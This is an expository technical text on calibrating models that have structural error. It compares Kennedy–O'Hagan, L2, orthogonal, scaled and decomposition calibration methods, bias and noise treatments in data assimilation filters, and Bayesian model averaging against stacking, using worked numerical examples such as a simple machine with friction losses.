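L2 calibration first fits a smooth curve to the readings without using the model, then finds the θ that minimizes the integral of the squared difference between the model and that curve. Usually only one value of θ minimizes this integral.

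For the simple machine, that minimum is at 0.566, the pseudo-true value that ordinary least squares approaches without any discrepancy term. Gu and Wang report that L2 calibration and ordinary least squares generally converge to the same value, although L2 calibration typically uses the data more efficiently when the model is imperfect. L2 calibration therefore treats the compensated value as the correct one, which suits a tuning parameter but not a physical one. Gu and Wang also object that it gives a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, and that it does not model the discrepancy, although doing so would improve predictions.

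#### Orthogonal processes

Plumlee's method keeps the Gaussian process but restricts it to discrepancies that are compatible with a chosen definition of θ. If θ minimises the squared gap, the derivative of that gap with respect to θ must be zero, which gives the condition

∫ [∂f(x, θ)/∂θ] δ(x) dx = 0

Mathematicians call two functions orthogonal when the integral of their product is zero. The condition therefore excludes any discrepancy that a small change in θ could partly remove. To impose it, Plumlee starts with an ordinary covariance r(x, x′) and subtracts the part that a change in the parameter could imitate:

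r_θ(x, x′) = r(x, x′) − h(x)ᵀH⁻¹h(x′)

Here h(x) is the integral of r(x, ξ) ∂f(ξ, θ)/∂θ over all settings ξ, and H is the corresponding double integral.

The orthogonal prior solves the wide posterior problem. Plumlee tested it on a falling ball with air resistance, using a model that omits the resistance. The calibrated model's trajectory remained very uncertain under Kennedy and O'Hagan's prior even when the readings had little noise, but under the orthogonal prior the uncertainty shrank with the noise.

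But the posterior does not shrink towards the physical values. In the example, the true gravitational acceleration is 10 and the true initial velocity is −1, but the model without air resistance follows the real path more closely with values of 6 and −1.5. For the simple machine, the condition becomes ∫xδ(x) dx = 0, so the discrepancy must be positive at some efforts and negative at others. The real losses make the discrepancy negative at every effort, and the integral from 0.1 to 4 is about −1.8, so the orthogonal prior excludes the true discrepancy.

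Plumlee defines the parameter as the value that minimises a loss, the modeller's chosen measure of misfit. The parameter therefore depends on reality, the model and the loss, and Plumlee does not claim that it recovers a physical value. The choice of loss can matter a good deal. For example, when the real function is 4x + x sin 5x and the model is θx, minimising the squared difference between them gives a θ of about 3.6. A loss that also counts differences in slope gives about 3.2, and neither value equals the coefficient 4 in the real function.

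The method also requires more computation. It replaces the integrals with sums over N sample points, so with n readings it needs about (n + N)²/2 covariance evaluations instead of n²/2. With 100 readings and 1,000 sample points, that is 605,000 instead of 5,000. Plumlee did not find a repeatable way to make N large enough without running into computational problems. Gu and Wang raise the more basic objection that, for a nonlinear model, the prior can also favour parameter values that fit worse than all their neighbours, because a derivative is zero at a maximum as well as at a minimum.

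#### Scaled processes

Gu and Wang's own method makes large discrepancies less probable without excluding them. They measure the overall size of a discrepancy by

Z = ∫ δ(x)² dx

A Gaussian process implies a probability distribution for Z. The scaled process multiplies this distribution by an exponential function that decreases as Z grows, at a rate set by λ. When λ is zero, the method is the same as Kennedy and O'Hagan's. As λ increases, the method moves towards L2 calibration but still provides a posterior distribution and a model of the discrepancy. If the modeller measures the size of the discrepancy only at the observed settings, the amount of computation is of the same order as for an ordinary Gaussian process.

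In the example with a single constant, the scaled process raised the average log-likelihood difference between the true and false values from 0.93 to 49.59. But Gu and Wang drew the new data from the scaled process, so the discrepancies in the test were as small as the method assumes. The simple machine's real discrepancy isn't small in this sense. Over efforts from 0.1 to 4, Z is 0.159 at the true slope of 0.65 and only 0.008 at 0.566, so the scaling favors 0.566 over the true slope.

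The choice of λ is another weakness. Gu and Wang set it to half the number of readings, a choice they call ad hoc, though it seemed to perform reasonably well. They judge whether a parameter is interpretable by how well the calibrated model predicts without its discrepancy term. By that standard, 0.566 is a better answer than 0.65 for the simple machine, even though an engineer would need 0.65 to calculate how much work the machine could do without losses.

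### Separating two kinds of discrepancy

*Physical Parameter Calibration* aims at the physical value itself. Its method, discrepancy decomposition, treats the gap between model and reality as the sum of two parts:

ζ(x) − f(x, θ) = α(x) + b(x)(θ − θ_p)

The function α(x) is the error that remains at the physical parameter value θ_p, and the second part is the extra error from using a different θ value. For the simple machine, α(x) is the lost work and b(x) is −x.

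Writing the gap this way does not remove the confounding, because α(x) can change to offset a change in θ_p and leave the sum the same. The modeller must therefore specify the integral of α(x) over some range in advance. The default is zero, which assumes that the model is right on average at the physical parameter value. Each uncertain parameter needs its own value for this integral, so the climate model that Yang and colleagues calibrated would need 34.

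*Physical Parameter Calibration* compares the results for the simple machine, whose true slope is 0.65, with those of Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan:

| Method and assumption | 31 readings | 61 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian process | 0.535 | 0.533 |
| Gaussian process with constraints on value and slope | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Decomposition, α averages zero from 0.2 to 4 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| Decomposition, α averages zero from 0.2 to 1 | 0.629 | 0.629 |
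| Decomposition, integral of α from 0.2 to 4 is −0.6035 | 0.650 | 0.650 |

The default assumption gives 0.574, only slightly better than L2 calibration, because it makes the slope an average of the machine's efficiency weighted by x. L2 calibration weights by x², which gives the highest efforts even more influence. Assuming that the model is right on average only at low effort gives 0.629, because the losses there are small. This assumption requires less knowledge than the conditions on derivatives, which *Physical Parameter Calibration* describes as hard to obtain in practice.

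The last row gives the exact answer because it uses the true integral of the losses, −0.6035, which the modeller could not have known because calculating it requires the true slope. A modeller who guessed half that value would get 0.612. In every decomposition row, the estimate is the same for 31 and 61 readings, so the remaining error comes almost entirely from the assumption.

The method's other tests fit this pattern. In the example where reality is 3x + sin(2πx), the default assumption is true because the sine wave averages zero, and the estimates are within 0.03 of the true value of 3. For a falling ball whose initial velocity is known, L2 calibration gives a gravitational acceleration of 7.41, the default assumption gives 7.76, and assuming that air resistance averages zero over the first half-second gives 8.94, all well below 10. In the last example, a vibrating spring whose model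 omits friction, the gap between model and reality does not have the assumed form. The method estimates the stiffness as 1.875 and L2 calibration gives 1.76, while the true value is 2.

Discrepancy decomposition can therefore recover a physical value only if the stated integral is correct. If the integral is wrong, the method still gives a unique value, but that value depends on the integral stated. *Physical Parameter Calibration* acknowledges this, noting that different constraints amount to different definitions of θ_p. The method's advantage over a Gaussian process with a vague prior is that the modeller can see which assumption determines the answer and try others.

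### Several outputs that share parameters

Many models have several outputs that depend on the same parameters. A given slope might fit a machine's work output with only a small discrepancy but require a large one to fit its heat output. Measuring both outputs could then narrow the range of plausible slopes.

The proof of confounding still applies if each output has its own discrepancy, since any θ can be paired with a set of discrepancies that reproduces all the outputs exactly. Extra outputs help because the prior makes it improbable that several discrepancies are large or irregular at once. Extra outputs may not help much if one parameter can imitate the effect of the same missing process on all of them.

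van Beek, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration*, studied this with artificial problems whose true parameter values they knew. They described all the simulated and measured outputs with one Gaussian process. The method gives each output a position in a two-dimensional space, learned from the data, and outputs that lie closer together have a stronger correlation. To estimate the uncertainty of the parameters, it approximates the posterior by a normal distribution around the best estimate.

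In one problem, with a single noise setting for all the measurements, the mean squared prediction error fell from between 0.40 and 0.47 with one measured output to 0.22 with three. The parameter estimates also generally improved, although one or two outputs were enough for some parameters and others needed all three.

The stated uncertainty did not reliably improve. Van Beek and colleagues scored the estimates by comparing their actual errors with their stated standard deviations, with zero meaning perfect agreement. In the other problem, the score was between 2.4 and 2.7 with one output and 2.6 with three. A setting that added only the minimum noise needed for the computation gave less accurate estimates but often scored better, because its wider intervals were less overconfident.

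Van Beek and colleagues also calibrated a model of lithium-ion battery electrodes with six unknown parameters and three measured outputs. The posterior was narrow for some parameters, such as a reaction rate constant, and wide for others, such as the electrical conductivity. The true values were unknown, so the result shows which parameters the data constrain under this model but not whether the narrow estimates are right. They state that their method does not guarantee recovery of the true parameters.

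### Prediction as the aim

Users who only want predictions may not mind the confounding. Kennedy and O'Hagan presented their method mainly as a way to predict while allowing for all sources of uncertainty and correcting for the model's faults. One of their examples used data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. After such an accident, officials need to know where the contamination is, and an accurate map is useful whether or not the model's coefficients have their physical values.

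Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model*, prove that the Kennedy-O’Hagan method's predictions converge to the real process for a common family of covariance functions, with either exact or noisy observations, even though its parameter estimates can be unreasonable. The choice of discrepancy model can also matter much less for prediction than for the parameters. In a test on a smooth curve with 15 data points, Gu and Wang found mean squared errors of 0.000754 for the ordinary Gaussian process and 0.000756 for the scaled one.

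These results concern settings within the range of the data and a system that stays the same. The split between model and discrepancy matters when an intervention changes only one of them. When the engineer eliminates the simple machine's friction losses, its output at an effort of 4 rises from 2.17 to 2.6. The discrepancy represents those losses, so the natural forecast of the new output omits it. A slope of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 then gives a forecast of 2.6. A slope of 0.535 with a discrepancy of 0.03 predicts the existing machine equally well, but its forecast is 2.14, which implies that removing the friction would slightly reduce the output.

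The engineer could recalibrate after the change, but that would be too late to help decide whether to make it. A modeller who expects such decisions needs outside evidence about the parameter or the missing process, such as a direct measurement of the friction. With that evidence, a discrepancy term is useful because it reduces how far the remaining error shifts the parameter estimate.

Forecasts raise a related difficulty even without an intervention, because when the setting x is time, every forecast lies outside the range of the data. If the correlation between discrepancies d days apart is exp[−(d/10)²], a correction based on the latest reading alone shrinks to 37% of its size after ten days and to 2% after twenty. The forecast then depends on the calibrated model, including any compensation in its parameters. The correction also applies only to the model's output, so the faulty dynamics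 still determine how the state changes from one step to the next.

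## Model-error terms inside a filter

An error term can go in a filter's observation equation, where it changes only the model's output at that moment, or in its dynamics equation, where it changes the state from which the next forecast starts.

### Errors in the output and errors in the dynamics

Suppose the system x′ = 0.9x + 1 has settled at 10. The model has the correct a of 0.9 but omits the inflow of 1, so it predicts 9, then 8.1, then 7.3. Its forecast is too low by 1 after one step, 1.9 after two and 6.5 after ten, because each step adds a new error of 1 to nine tenths of the previous error.

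If one-step forecasts are 1 too low, a modeller could add 1 to every output. This corrects the one-step forecast but raises the ten-step forecast only from 3.5 to 4.5, when the true value is 10. Adding 1 to the dynamics instead makes both forecasts exact. An output correction is right for an instrument that reads 1 too low, because that error never enters the state and remains 1 at every forecast horizon.

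Regular observations limit the build-up of a dynamics error but don't stop it. Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, calculates the level it reaches in a Kalman filter whose dynamics have a constant error b. For a single measured quantity that the model multiplies by M at each step, the average forecast error follows

next error = M(1 − K) × current error + b

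where K is the gain. The error settles at b/[1 − M(1 − K)]. With M = 0.9, b = −1 and K = 0.5, forecasts are on average 1.82 too low and corrected states 0.91 too low.

The filter therefore raises its forecasts by 0.91 on average, which is 91% of the missing inflow. Weather centres use such average corrections to diagnose model error. Adding 0.91 to the dynamics and running the filter again would recover most of the rest. Bach proves that repeating this procedure brings the average innovation to zero if the dynamics are linear and the observations are unbiased.

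Biased observations can look like a missing process. Suppose a system with an inflow of 1 follows x′ = 0.9x + 1, and let z = x − 10. Then z′ = 0.9z, which describes a system with no inflow. An instrument that reads 10 too high on the system without inflow can therefore give exactly the same readings as an accurate instrument on the system with inflow. The average correction is 0.91 in both cases, so a modeller could add an inflow that does not exist.

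Some biases in unmeasured quantities have no effect on the observations. Bach tested the repeated correction on a linear system with four variables and two measurements, each the sum of two variables. The overall bias fell sharply in the first round and then levelled off at about 0.39, close to the 0.38 that, in theory, no method could remove using only those observations.

### Process noise and inflation

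Process noise requires the fewest assumptions, because the modeller specifies only the size of the model's errors, not their direction. More process noise makes the forecast less certain, so the filter gives more weight to the observations.

In the system with the missing inflow, a gain of 0.5 corresponds to a process-noise variance of 0.6 times the measurement variance. Raising the process-noise variance to 3.4 times the measurement variance increases the gain to 0.8. The average error then shrinks from −1.82 to −1.22 in the forecasts and from −0.91 to −0.24 in the corrected states. No amount of process noise can reduce the average forecast error below 1 in magnitude, because even a forecast that starts from the exact state lacks the inflow. The higher gain also lets more measurement error into the corrected state.

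Ensemble filters often use inflation, which widens the spread of the copies directly. *Accounting for model error in ensemble variational data assimilation* (2026) calls this a pragmatic way to compensate for neglected uncertainty. Multiplicative inflation multiplies the forecast covariance by a factor 1 + Δ, which assumes that model errors have the same pattern as the existing spread. Additive inflation adds a different random field to each copy. These fields average to zero, so the ensemble mean does not change.

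Li, Kalnay and colleagues (2009), in *Accounting for Model Errors in Ensemble Data Assimilation*, compared both kinds using 30 copies of SPEEDY, the simplified atmospheric model that Ruiz and Pulido also used. They took artificial observations first from SPEEDY itself, then from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines real observations with a more detailed model. With the reanalysis, the error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, about halfway up the atmosphere by mass, rose from 2.4 metres to 50, but the spread of the ensemble barely changed because every copy had the same faults.

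Both kinds of inflation helped considerably, but additive inflation worked better, with a height error of 23.8 metres. Li and colleagues had to tune its strength and choose suitable random fields. For these fields, they used six-hour weather changes from the reanalysis for January and February of five earlier years, with the average removed.

### Estimating a bias

Bias estimation assumes that part of the error persists. Li and colleagues used a method that Dee and da Silva published in 1998, which estimates the forecast's bias b before correcting the state. For a quantity that the instruments measure directly, the update is

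new b = old b − K_b [y − (x_f − old b)]

new x = (x_f − new b) + K_x [y − (x_f − new b)]

Here x_f is the forecast, y the observation and K_x the usual gain. The gain for the bias is

K_b = αP / [(1 + α)P + R]

where P is the forecast variance and R the measurement variance. The user chooses α, the assumed ratio of the bias's variance to the forecast's. Before the next observation, the filter multiplies b by a damping factor μ.

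Suppose P and R are both 1, α is 0.5, the forecast is 9, the reading is 10 and the old bias estimate is zero. K_b is then 0.2, so the new bias estimate is −0.2. Subtracting it raises the forecast to 9.2, and the usual correction raises the state to 9.6.

With no damping (μ = 1), the filter diverged, meaning its estimates kept moving further from reality. A μ of 0.9 worked, but damping prevents the filter from completely removing a constant error. If the uncorrected forecasts in the example were always 1 too low, the bias estimate would level off at −0.71.

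The height errors show that neither treatment was sufficient alone:

| Treatment | Height error (m) |
|---|---|
| Perfect model | 2.4 |
| Flawed model, untreated | 50 |
| Bias estimation, best setting | 33.9 |
| Additive inflation, best setting | 23.8 |
| Both, best setting | 17.3 |

Bias estimation can't remove errors that change quickly, and additive inflation leaves the average error in the model. Li and colleagues also caution that better models are less affected by model error than SPEEDY was here.

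The bias correction was applied only when observations arrived and left the model's equations unchanged. In 48-hour forecasts, the combined method kept a clear advantage over additive inflation for height, but its advantage shrank for most other variables. The method also assumes that observations are unbiased, and it did much worse where they were sparse, such as over the southern oceans.

### Errors that persist for a while

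Process noise usually represents errors that are unrelated from one step to the next, and a constant bias represents an error that never changes. Amezcua, Ren and Van Leeuwen (2023), in *Using the (Iterative) Ensemble Kalman Smoother to Estimate the Time Correlation*, treat these as the two extremes of one formula. The correlation between the model errors at times t and t′ is

exp(−|t − t′|/ω)

As ω approaches zero, the errors become independent noise. As ω grows without limit, they become a constant bias.

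Amezcua and colleagues estimated ω with an ensemble Kalman smoother, which corrects a whole window of time steps at once. The smoother used 200 copies of a linear test model with one variable. They supplied the correct error size and correlation formula. With readings at all 20 steps of each window, the estimate came close to the true ω of 0.5, but after 80 windows the remaining gap was much larger than the stated uncertainty. An iterative version of the smoother, which makes each correction in several smaller steps, closed the gap.

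They then gave the errors a decaying, oscillating correlation with two unknown parameters. Even with a reading at every step, the ordinary smoother converged to wrong values of both parameters, with a shrinking variance. The iterative smoother came close to the true values with 20 readings per window. With only one reading per window, it could not distinguish between many combinations of the two parameters.

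Neither test involved structural error, since the assumed model had the right form. In a third test, the data came from the logistic map, a simple chaotic equation, while the forecast model was linear with correlated errors. The iterative smoother succeeded only with an observation at every step, a reformulation of the unknowns and step sizes that shrank during the iterations. Even then, it converged very slowly. The problem is difficult because these parameters affect the observations only through random errors, so a single window provides little information about them. Amezcua and colleagues conclude that the observations may well not contain enough information to determine the parameters.

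### Corrections that depend on the state

Many model errors vary with conditions. The cubic force missing from Wang's oscillator, for example, acted only at certain positions. If such an error is positive in some states and negative in others, much of it averages out, so a constant correction misses it. Bach shows that such a correction can even increase the average innovation in this situation.

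Li and colleagues included an early state-dependent correction in their comparison. They ran SPEEDY for six hours at a time from reanalysis states in five earlier winters and recorded its errors. From these they estimated a constant bias, a daily cycle and a few patterns that linked the error to the state. Combined with a little additive inflation, the correction gave more accurate states than any other method, and its advantage was largest where observations were sparse. They warn that the result may be too optimistic, because the reanalysis provided both the training data and the truth for the test.

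Levine and Stuart (2021), in *A Framework for Machine Learning of Model Error in Dynamical Systems*, describe the general approach. The modeller keeps the known equation f₀ and adds an unknown function m:

x′ = f₀(x) + m(x)

With accurate data on x, fitting m is a regression. The modeller subtracts f₀(x) from each observed next value and finds the function of x that best predicts the remainder. If f₀(x) = 0.9x and the model omits a constant inflow of 1, the remainder is 1 at every x, so the regression recovers the inflow exactly.

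The test used noise-free data from the Lorenz '63 system, a standard chaotic model with three variables, and measured how long a forecast stayed within 5% of the true path. For small and moderate errors in f₀, the combined model's forecasts stayed within this limit much longer than those from f₀ alone or from a model learned entirely from data. With very large errors, the combined model lost this advantage and could do worse than the model learned from data.

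Using m(x) also means assuming that the current state contains all the information needed to predict the error. Levine and Stuart examined this assumption with a system of nine observed variables coupled to hidden ones. The correction worked well when the hidden variables changed much faster than the observed ones, because their effects averaged out. When the two speeds were similar, forecasts improved less, because the error also depended on the past.

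#### Learning from a filter's corrections

Real observations are noisy and incomplete, so many researchers train a neural network to predict a filter's corrections from the state. Bach shows that for linear dynamics, each correction is a noisy measurement of only the part of the model error accumulated over the filter's recent steps that the observations reveal. If the dynamics are nonlinear, the network can also learn corrections that the filter would have made with a perfect model.

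In *Batched NN 4D-Var*, Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026) applied learned corrections to the forecast model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Their network has about 1.2 million parameters. The forecast model adds the network's output to the state after each time step, so the correction acts on the dynamics. They first trained the network on four years of past corrections. In forecasts for 2025, a year outside the training data, it reduced errors by up to about 4%. The benefit peaked after one or two days and then faded.

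Farchi and colleagues then continued the training through ten months of 2024, updating the network as new observations arrived. In the most successful version, each update used 48 hours of observations. Errors in the height of the 500 hPa level fell by more than 10% in forecasts of up to three days that started during the training period. Part of this gain may have come from that version's use of observations made after the forecasts' starting time. When they froze the network at successive stages of training and tested it on 2025, its forecasts were worse the longer it had trained.

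They suggest this happened because model error varies with the season and the weather regime, so a network that learns in chronological order may not retain general patterns. They changed the procedure to process periods in random order and average the updates from several periods at a time. The resulting networks consistently improved forecasts for 2025. The sequential network's good forecasts during training therefore did not show that it had learned a correction that would remain valid.

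### Several explanations for one innovation

All these treatments use the same innovations. The earlier single-correction example started from x = 5 and a = 0.9, so the model predicted 4.5. The reading was 5.5, and the true next value was 5.95. The table extends this example with either process noise or a constant bias in the dynamics, each with a variance of 4.

| Added term | New a | New x | New bias | Next forecast |
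|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 5.00 | – | 5.00 |
| Process noise | 0.91 | 5.44 | – | 4.96 |
| Bias | 0.91 | 5.44 | 0.89 | 5.85 |

Process noise and the bias term protect the parameter *a* equally well and give the same state estimate. Their next forecasts differ because the filter discards the noise after one step but keeps the bias.

This protection is harmful if the error was in a. If there were no inflow and the true a were 1.1, the reading and every estimate in the table would be the same. The filter with the bias term would have moved a only from 0.90 to 0.91, because most of the correction went to the bias. Its next forecast would still be reasonable, 5.85 when the true value is 6.05. But at x = 20 it would predict 19.1 when the true next value is 22.

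Readings at different values of x can eventually separate a constant bias from a, because the effect of a grows with x. A correction that may be any function of x removes this possibility, since

m(x) = 1 + (0.9 − a)x

reproduces the system exactly for every a. This is the confounding of the Kennedy-O'Hagan method again, now in the dynamics. Levine and Stuart's Lorenz experiments include such a case. The only fault in the known equations was a parameter that was too low, and the learned function supplied the missing amount. The forecasts improved although the parameter in the equations remained wrong.

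Other components compete in the same way. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the best value of α fell from 0.75 to 0.5 when they doubled a small amount of additive noise, because the noise had already increased the variance from which the filter calculates the bias gain. Farchi and colleagues warn that errors in the initial state can leak into the network's parameters when a system estimates both. They therefore fixed the state at an existing estimate while training the network, which meant using the observations twice. *Accounting for model error in ensemble variational data assimilation* lists observation bias and faults in the filter itself as other possible causes of a correction.

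*Auto-differentiable data assimilation* (2026) describes a more flexible framework that learns the state, the forecast model and the filter's settings together from the same data. The forecast model may be a neural network, whose parameters need not correspond one to one to those of the real system. An engineer could not read a physical constant from such a model, even if it predicted well.

A modeller who wants to learn a parameter therefore has to restrict the error term, for example by requiring it to be small, to change slowly or to act only on a process known to be faulty. The data cannot fully justify such a restriction, because a less restricted term would fit them at least as well.

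### Changing the updating rule

The treatments so far add something to the model. Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026), in *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, instead change the usual rule for learning from observations. They aim to prevent the filter from becoming overconfident when the model is wrong, without requiring the user to know what is wrong with the model.

Bayes' rule is equivalent to choosing the distribution q for the state that minimises

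−∫ q(x) log p(y|x) dx + KL(q, forecast)

The first term measures how badly the possible states predict the observation y. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the forecast distribution, which penalises moving far from the forecast. The predictively oriented filter reverses the order of the logarithm and the integral in the first term:

−log ∫ q(x) p(y|x) dx + KL(q, forecast)

Bayes' rule scores each possible state separately and averages the scores, so a distribution concentrated on the best state scores best. The new rule scores the combined prediction of all the states, and a spread of states can predict better than any one of them. Suppose a model describes readings as a constant plus noise of variance 1, but the readings actually have a variance of 4. As data accumulate, the Bayesian distribution for the constant narrows to a point, and the predictions keep a variance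 of about 1. Predictions score best on average if the distribution for the constant keeps a variance of 3, which gives the predictions the correct variance of 4.

The exact solution is usually too slow to compute, so Shen and colleagues restrict q to Gaussian distributions and find the best mean and variance numerically. Suppose the forecast and measurement variances are both 1. An ordinary Kalman filter reduces the state's variance to 0.5 whatever the reading. The new filter reduces it to 0.62 if the reading equals the forecast. If they differ by 4, it raises the variance to 2.29 and moves the state by only 0.93, compared with 2 for the ordinary filter. A single outlier therefore has less influence, but the larger variance gives the next reading more weight, so the filter can adapt over the following steps if the system has changed.

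#### Tests and limits

Shen and colleagues first tracked a simulated object moving in two dimensions, in 500 runs of 1,000 steps each. The new filter gave the most accurate positions when the dynamics were wrong, especially when the object made sudden manoeuvres missing from the model. When the only fault was occasional large measurement errors, a filter designed to discount outliers did better.

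The other test used a 60-variable version of Lorenz '96, a chaotic model, with external forcing that switched at random between two settings. The filters assumed one setting throughout. Two of the filters that discount outliers did worse than an ordinary extended Kalman filter because they repeatedly rejected readings that disagreed with the faulty forecasts. The new filter was more accurate than the ordinary one. Users don't have to tune it to the expected fault, but it took 10 to 20 times as long as a Kalman filter, and its theoretical properties are still poorly understood.

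The new rule is less useful for learning causes. A variance that stays large suggests that something is wrong, but it doesn't distinguish between a missing inflow, a changing parameter and a bad instrument. The filter's uncertainty can also shrink when a wrong model predicts well. If the system with the missing inflow stays at 10, for example, the filter could estimate a as 1.0 with little uncertainty.

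## Ensembles of several models

The methods described so far correct or extend a single set of equations. A multi-model ensemble runs several models with different equations and compares or combines their forecasts. This differs from an ensemble Kalman filter, in which all copies of the model share the same equations.

In the system with the missing inflow, the plausible values of a in the model x′ = ax might range from 0.99 to 1.01 after a long record near x = 10. If someone then shuts off the inflow, a thousand copies of the model with values in this range predict an x between about 9 and 11 after ten steps, and adding more copies would not extend the predictions beyond that. A single run of a second model, which includes an inflow that can be shut off, correctly predicts 3.5.

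Many ensembles vary both the equations and the initial conditions. The ENSEMBLES project, which *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting* (2016) takes as its starting point, ran seven seasonal forecasting models from nine initial conditions each, so its 63 runs used only seven sets of equations.

### Bayesian model averaging

The classic way to combine models is Bayesian model averaging, which treats the choice of model as one more unknown. For models M₁ to M_K and data y, the forecast of a new observation ỹ is

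p(ỹ | y) = Σ p(M_k | y) p(ỹ | M_k, y)

and the weight of each model is its posterior probability,

p(M_k | y) = p(M_k) p(y | M_k) / Σ p(M_j) p(y | M_j)

Here p(M_k) is the model's prior probability. The marginal likelihood p(y | M_k) is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior for its parameters.

After each new observation, each model's weight is multiplied by the probability density that the model had forecast for that observation, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose two filters with different equations start with weights of 0.5. If the next reading has a density of 0.3 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. Engineers call a set of filters run in parallel like this a filter bank. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, point out that its usual form is equivalent to Bayesian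 model averaging.

Whether these weights make sense depends on what the set of models contains. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, follow earlier statisticians in calling a set closed if one of its models is the true process. They call it open if none of its models is the true process and nobody can write that process down. In a closed set, averaging is optimal if the priors are right. In an open set, the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from reality eventually gets all the weight, much as the posterior within one model concentrates at its pseudo-true value, so the average reduces to that model's predictions.

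The weights also depend on details that hardly affect the forecasts. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1, and its prior has a standard deviation of 10. Raising the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the parameter's estimate, because the prior is already nearly flat between −1 and 1. But it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100, because the wider prior puts more of its probability on values that fit badly.

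### A fair coin and two biased models

Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees have long noticed that Bayesian methods give these trees suspiciously high probabilities. The same data can give near-certain support to conflicting trees under different assumptions about how DNA changes. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) uses a simple coin example to explain how this can happen.

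The coin is fair, but the two models say that the probability of heads is 0.4 and 0.6. They are equally wrong, and each starts with a probability of one half. After n tosses with x heads, the odds in favour of the 0.4 model are

(0.4/0.6)^(2x − n)

Although a fair coin favours neither model, in almost every large dataset one of the two has a posterior probability above 99%, and chance determines which. The posterior probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the number of heads is within five of n/2. With 1,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 500 by about 16, and the posterior probability is in that range in only 27% of datasets. With a million tosses, the typical difference from n/2 is 500, and the share falls below 1%.

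This result occurs because the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk, moving up or down by 0.405 with equal probability at each toss. Its average stays at zero, but its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses, and a log odds of 4.6 already corresponds to a probability of 99%.

Two real models are unlikely to be exactly equally wrong, so Yang and Zhu also compared 0.42 with 0.6. The 0.42 model is closer to the truth and eventually receives nearly all the probability. After 1,000 tosses, however, the worse model has a probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. The log odds then average 7.4 in favour of the better model, or about 1,700 to 1, but their standard deviation is 11.5. For every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611, the worse model has a probability above 99% in more than 1% of datasets, which is too often. A user cannot tell from such a probability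 whether the dataset is large enough to be trusted.

### Nine models of the economy

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar behaviour in a well-known study by Smets and Wouters, who compared a DSGE model, a type of economic model that grew out of the Lucas critique, with eight variants that fix some of its parameters. One variant had a posterior probability of 0.99 and the base version 0.01, leaving almost nothing for the other seven.

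To test how much this result depended on the particular historical record, Oelrich and colleagues made 1,000 artificial records by joining randomly chosen blocks of the original, which preserves most of the dependence between neighbouring quarters. They recalculated the probabilities for each record. In 35% of the records, one model's probability exceeded 0.99, but that model was not always the same, and five different models reached this level in at least one record. Resampling only approximates what a different history would have produced, but these results are hard to reconcile with 99% certainty about one variant. Smets and Wouters went on to use the base version.

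The same thing happened with models of how three brain regions interact when people hear speech. With the original data, the probability that the sound signal enters through one particular region alone was 1.00, but some resampled datasets conclusively supported another region.

#### Three causes

Oelrich and colleagues traced the instability to three causes by working out how much the comparison of two linear regressions varies between datasets. The Bayes factor B is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods. If both models assume the same known error variance σ², then

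Var(log B) = rD + ½r²C

D is the squared distance between the two models' best predictions, summed over all observations and measured in units of σ². C counts the flexibility the models do not share, and r is the real error variance divided by σ².

Suppose there are 400 observations and the two models' best predictions differ by half of the assumed standard deviation at each one. D is then 400 × 0.25 = 100. If each model has ten predictors that are unrelated to the other's, C is about 20. If the assumed error variance is correct, r is 1 and the variance of log B is 110. Its standard deviation is about 10.5, or a factor of 36,000 in the odds. If the real variance is four times what the models assume, the variance of log B rises to 560.

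Overconfidence is likely when the models approximate reality in very different ways, when they are flexible in different ways, and when they underestimate how much the data vary. The third problem also occurs in filters whose stated variances are too small.

The first cause creates a dilemma in choosing models, because widely different models represent the uncertainty about the equations better than near-copies do but also make the probabilities less stable. Oelrich and colleagues note that the usual advice to choose models at the extremes of the range of possibilities works well only if many other models fill the space between them. A single larger model can sometimes fill that space. For example, x′ = ax + c contains both the model without an inflow (c = 0) and the true system (a = 0.9, c = 1), with a continuous range of possibilities in between. Yao and colleagues also prefer such an expansion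 where feasible. It often isn't, because research groups build models separately and in forms that do not fit inside one another.

### Other ways to weight models

Statisticians have proposed several alternatives, which pursue different aims. Suppose 1,000 tosses of the fair coin give 516 heads, an ordinary result. The following weights for the 0.6 model come from applying each method to the two biased models:

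| Method | What it looks for | Weight of the 0.6 model |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | The best single model | 0.999998 |
| Stacking | The mixture that predicts best | 0.58 |
| Bagged posterior | Model probabilities that are stable across datasets | 0.84 |
| Dynamic model averaging | The best single model at present | Depends on the order of the tosses |

#### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast as good as possible. In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, the weights w_k maximise

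Σ log Σ w_k p(y_i | y₋ᵢ, M_k)

where the outer sum runs over the observations and the inner one over the models. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The symbol y₋ᵢ stands for all the data except y_i, so no model gets credit for predicting an observation that it has already used. For a time series, the natural replacement is the data before y_i, which makes each term the score of a one-step forecast.

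If the 0.6 model has weight w, the mixture predicts heads with probability 0.4 + 0.2w. The score is highest when this equals the observed share of heads, 0.516, which gives w = 0.58. With more tosses, w approaches 0.5 and the mixture's forecast approaches the true probability, although both models are still wrong. A stacking weight is therefore not the probability that a model is true.

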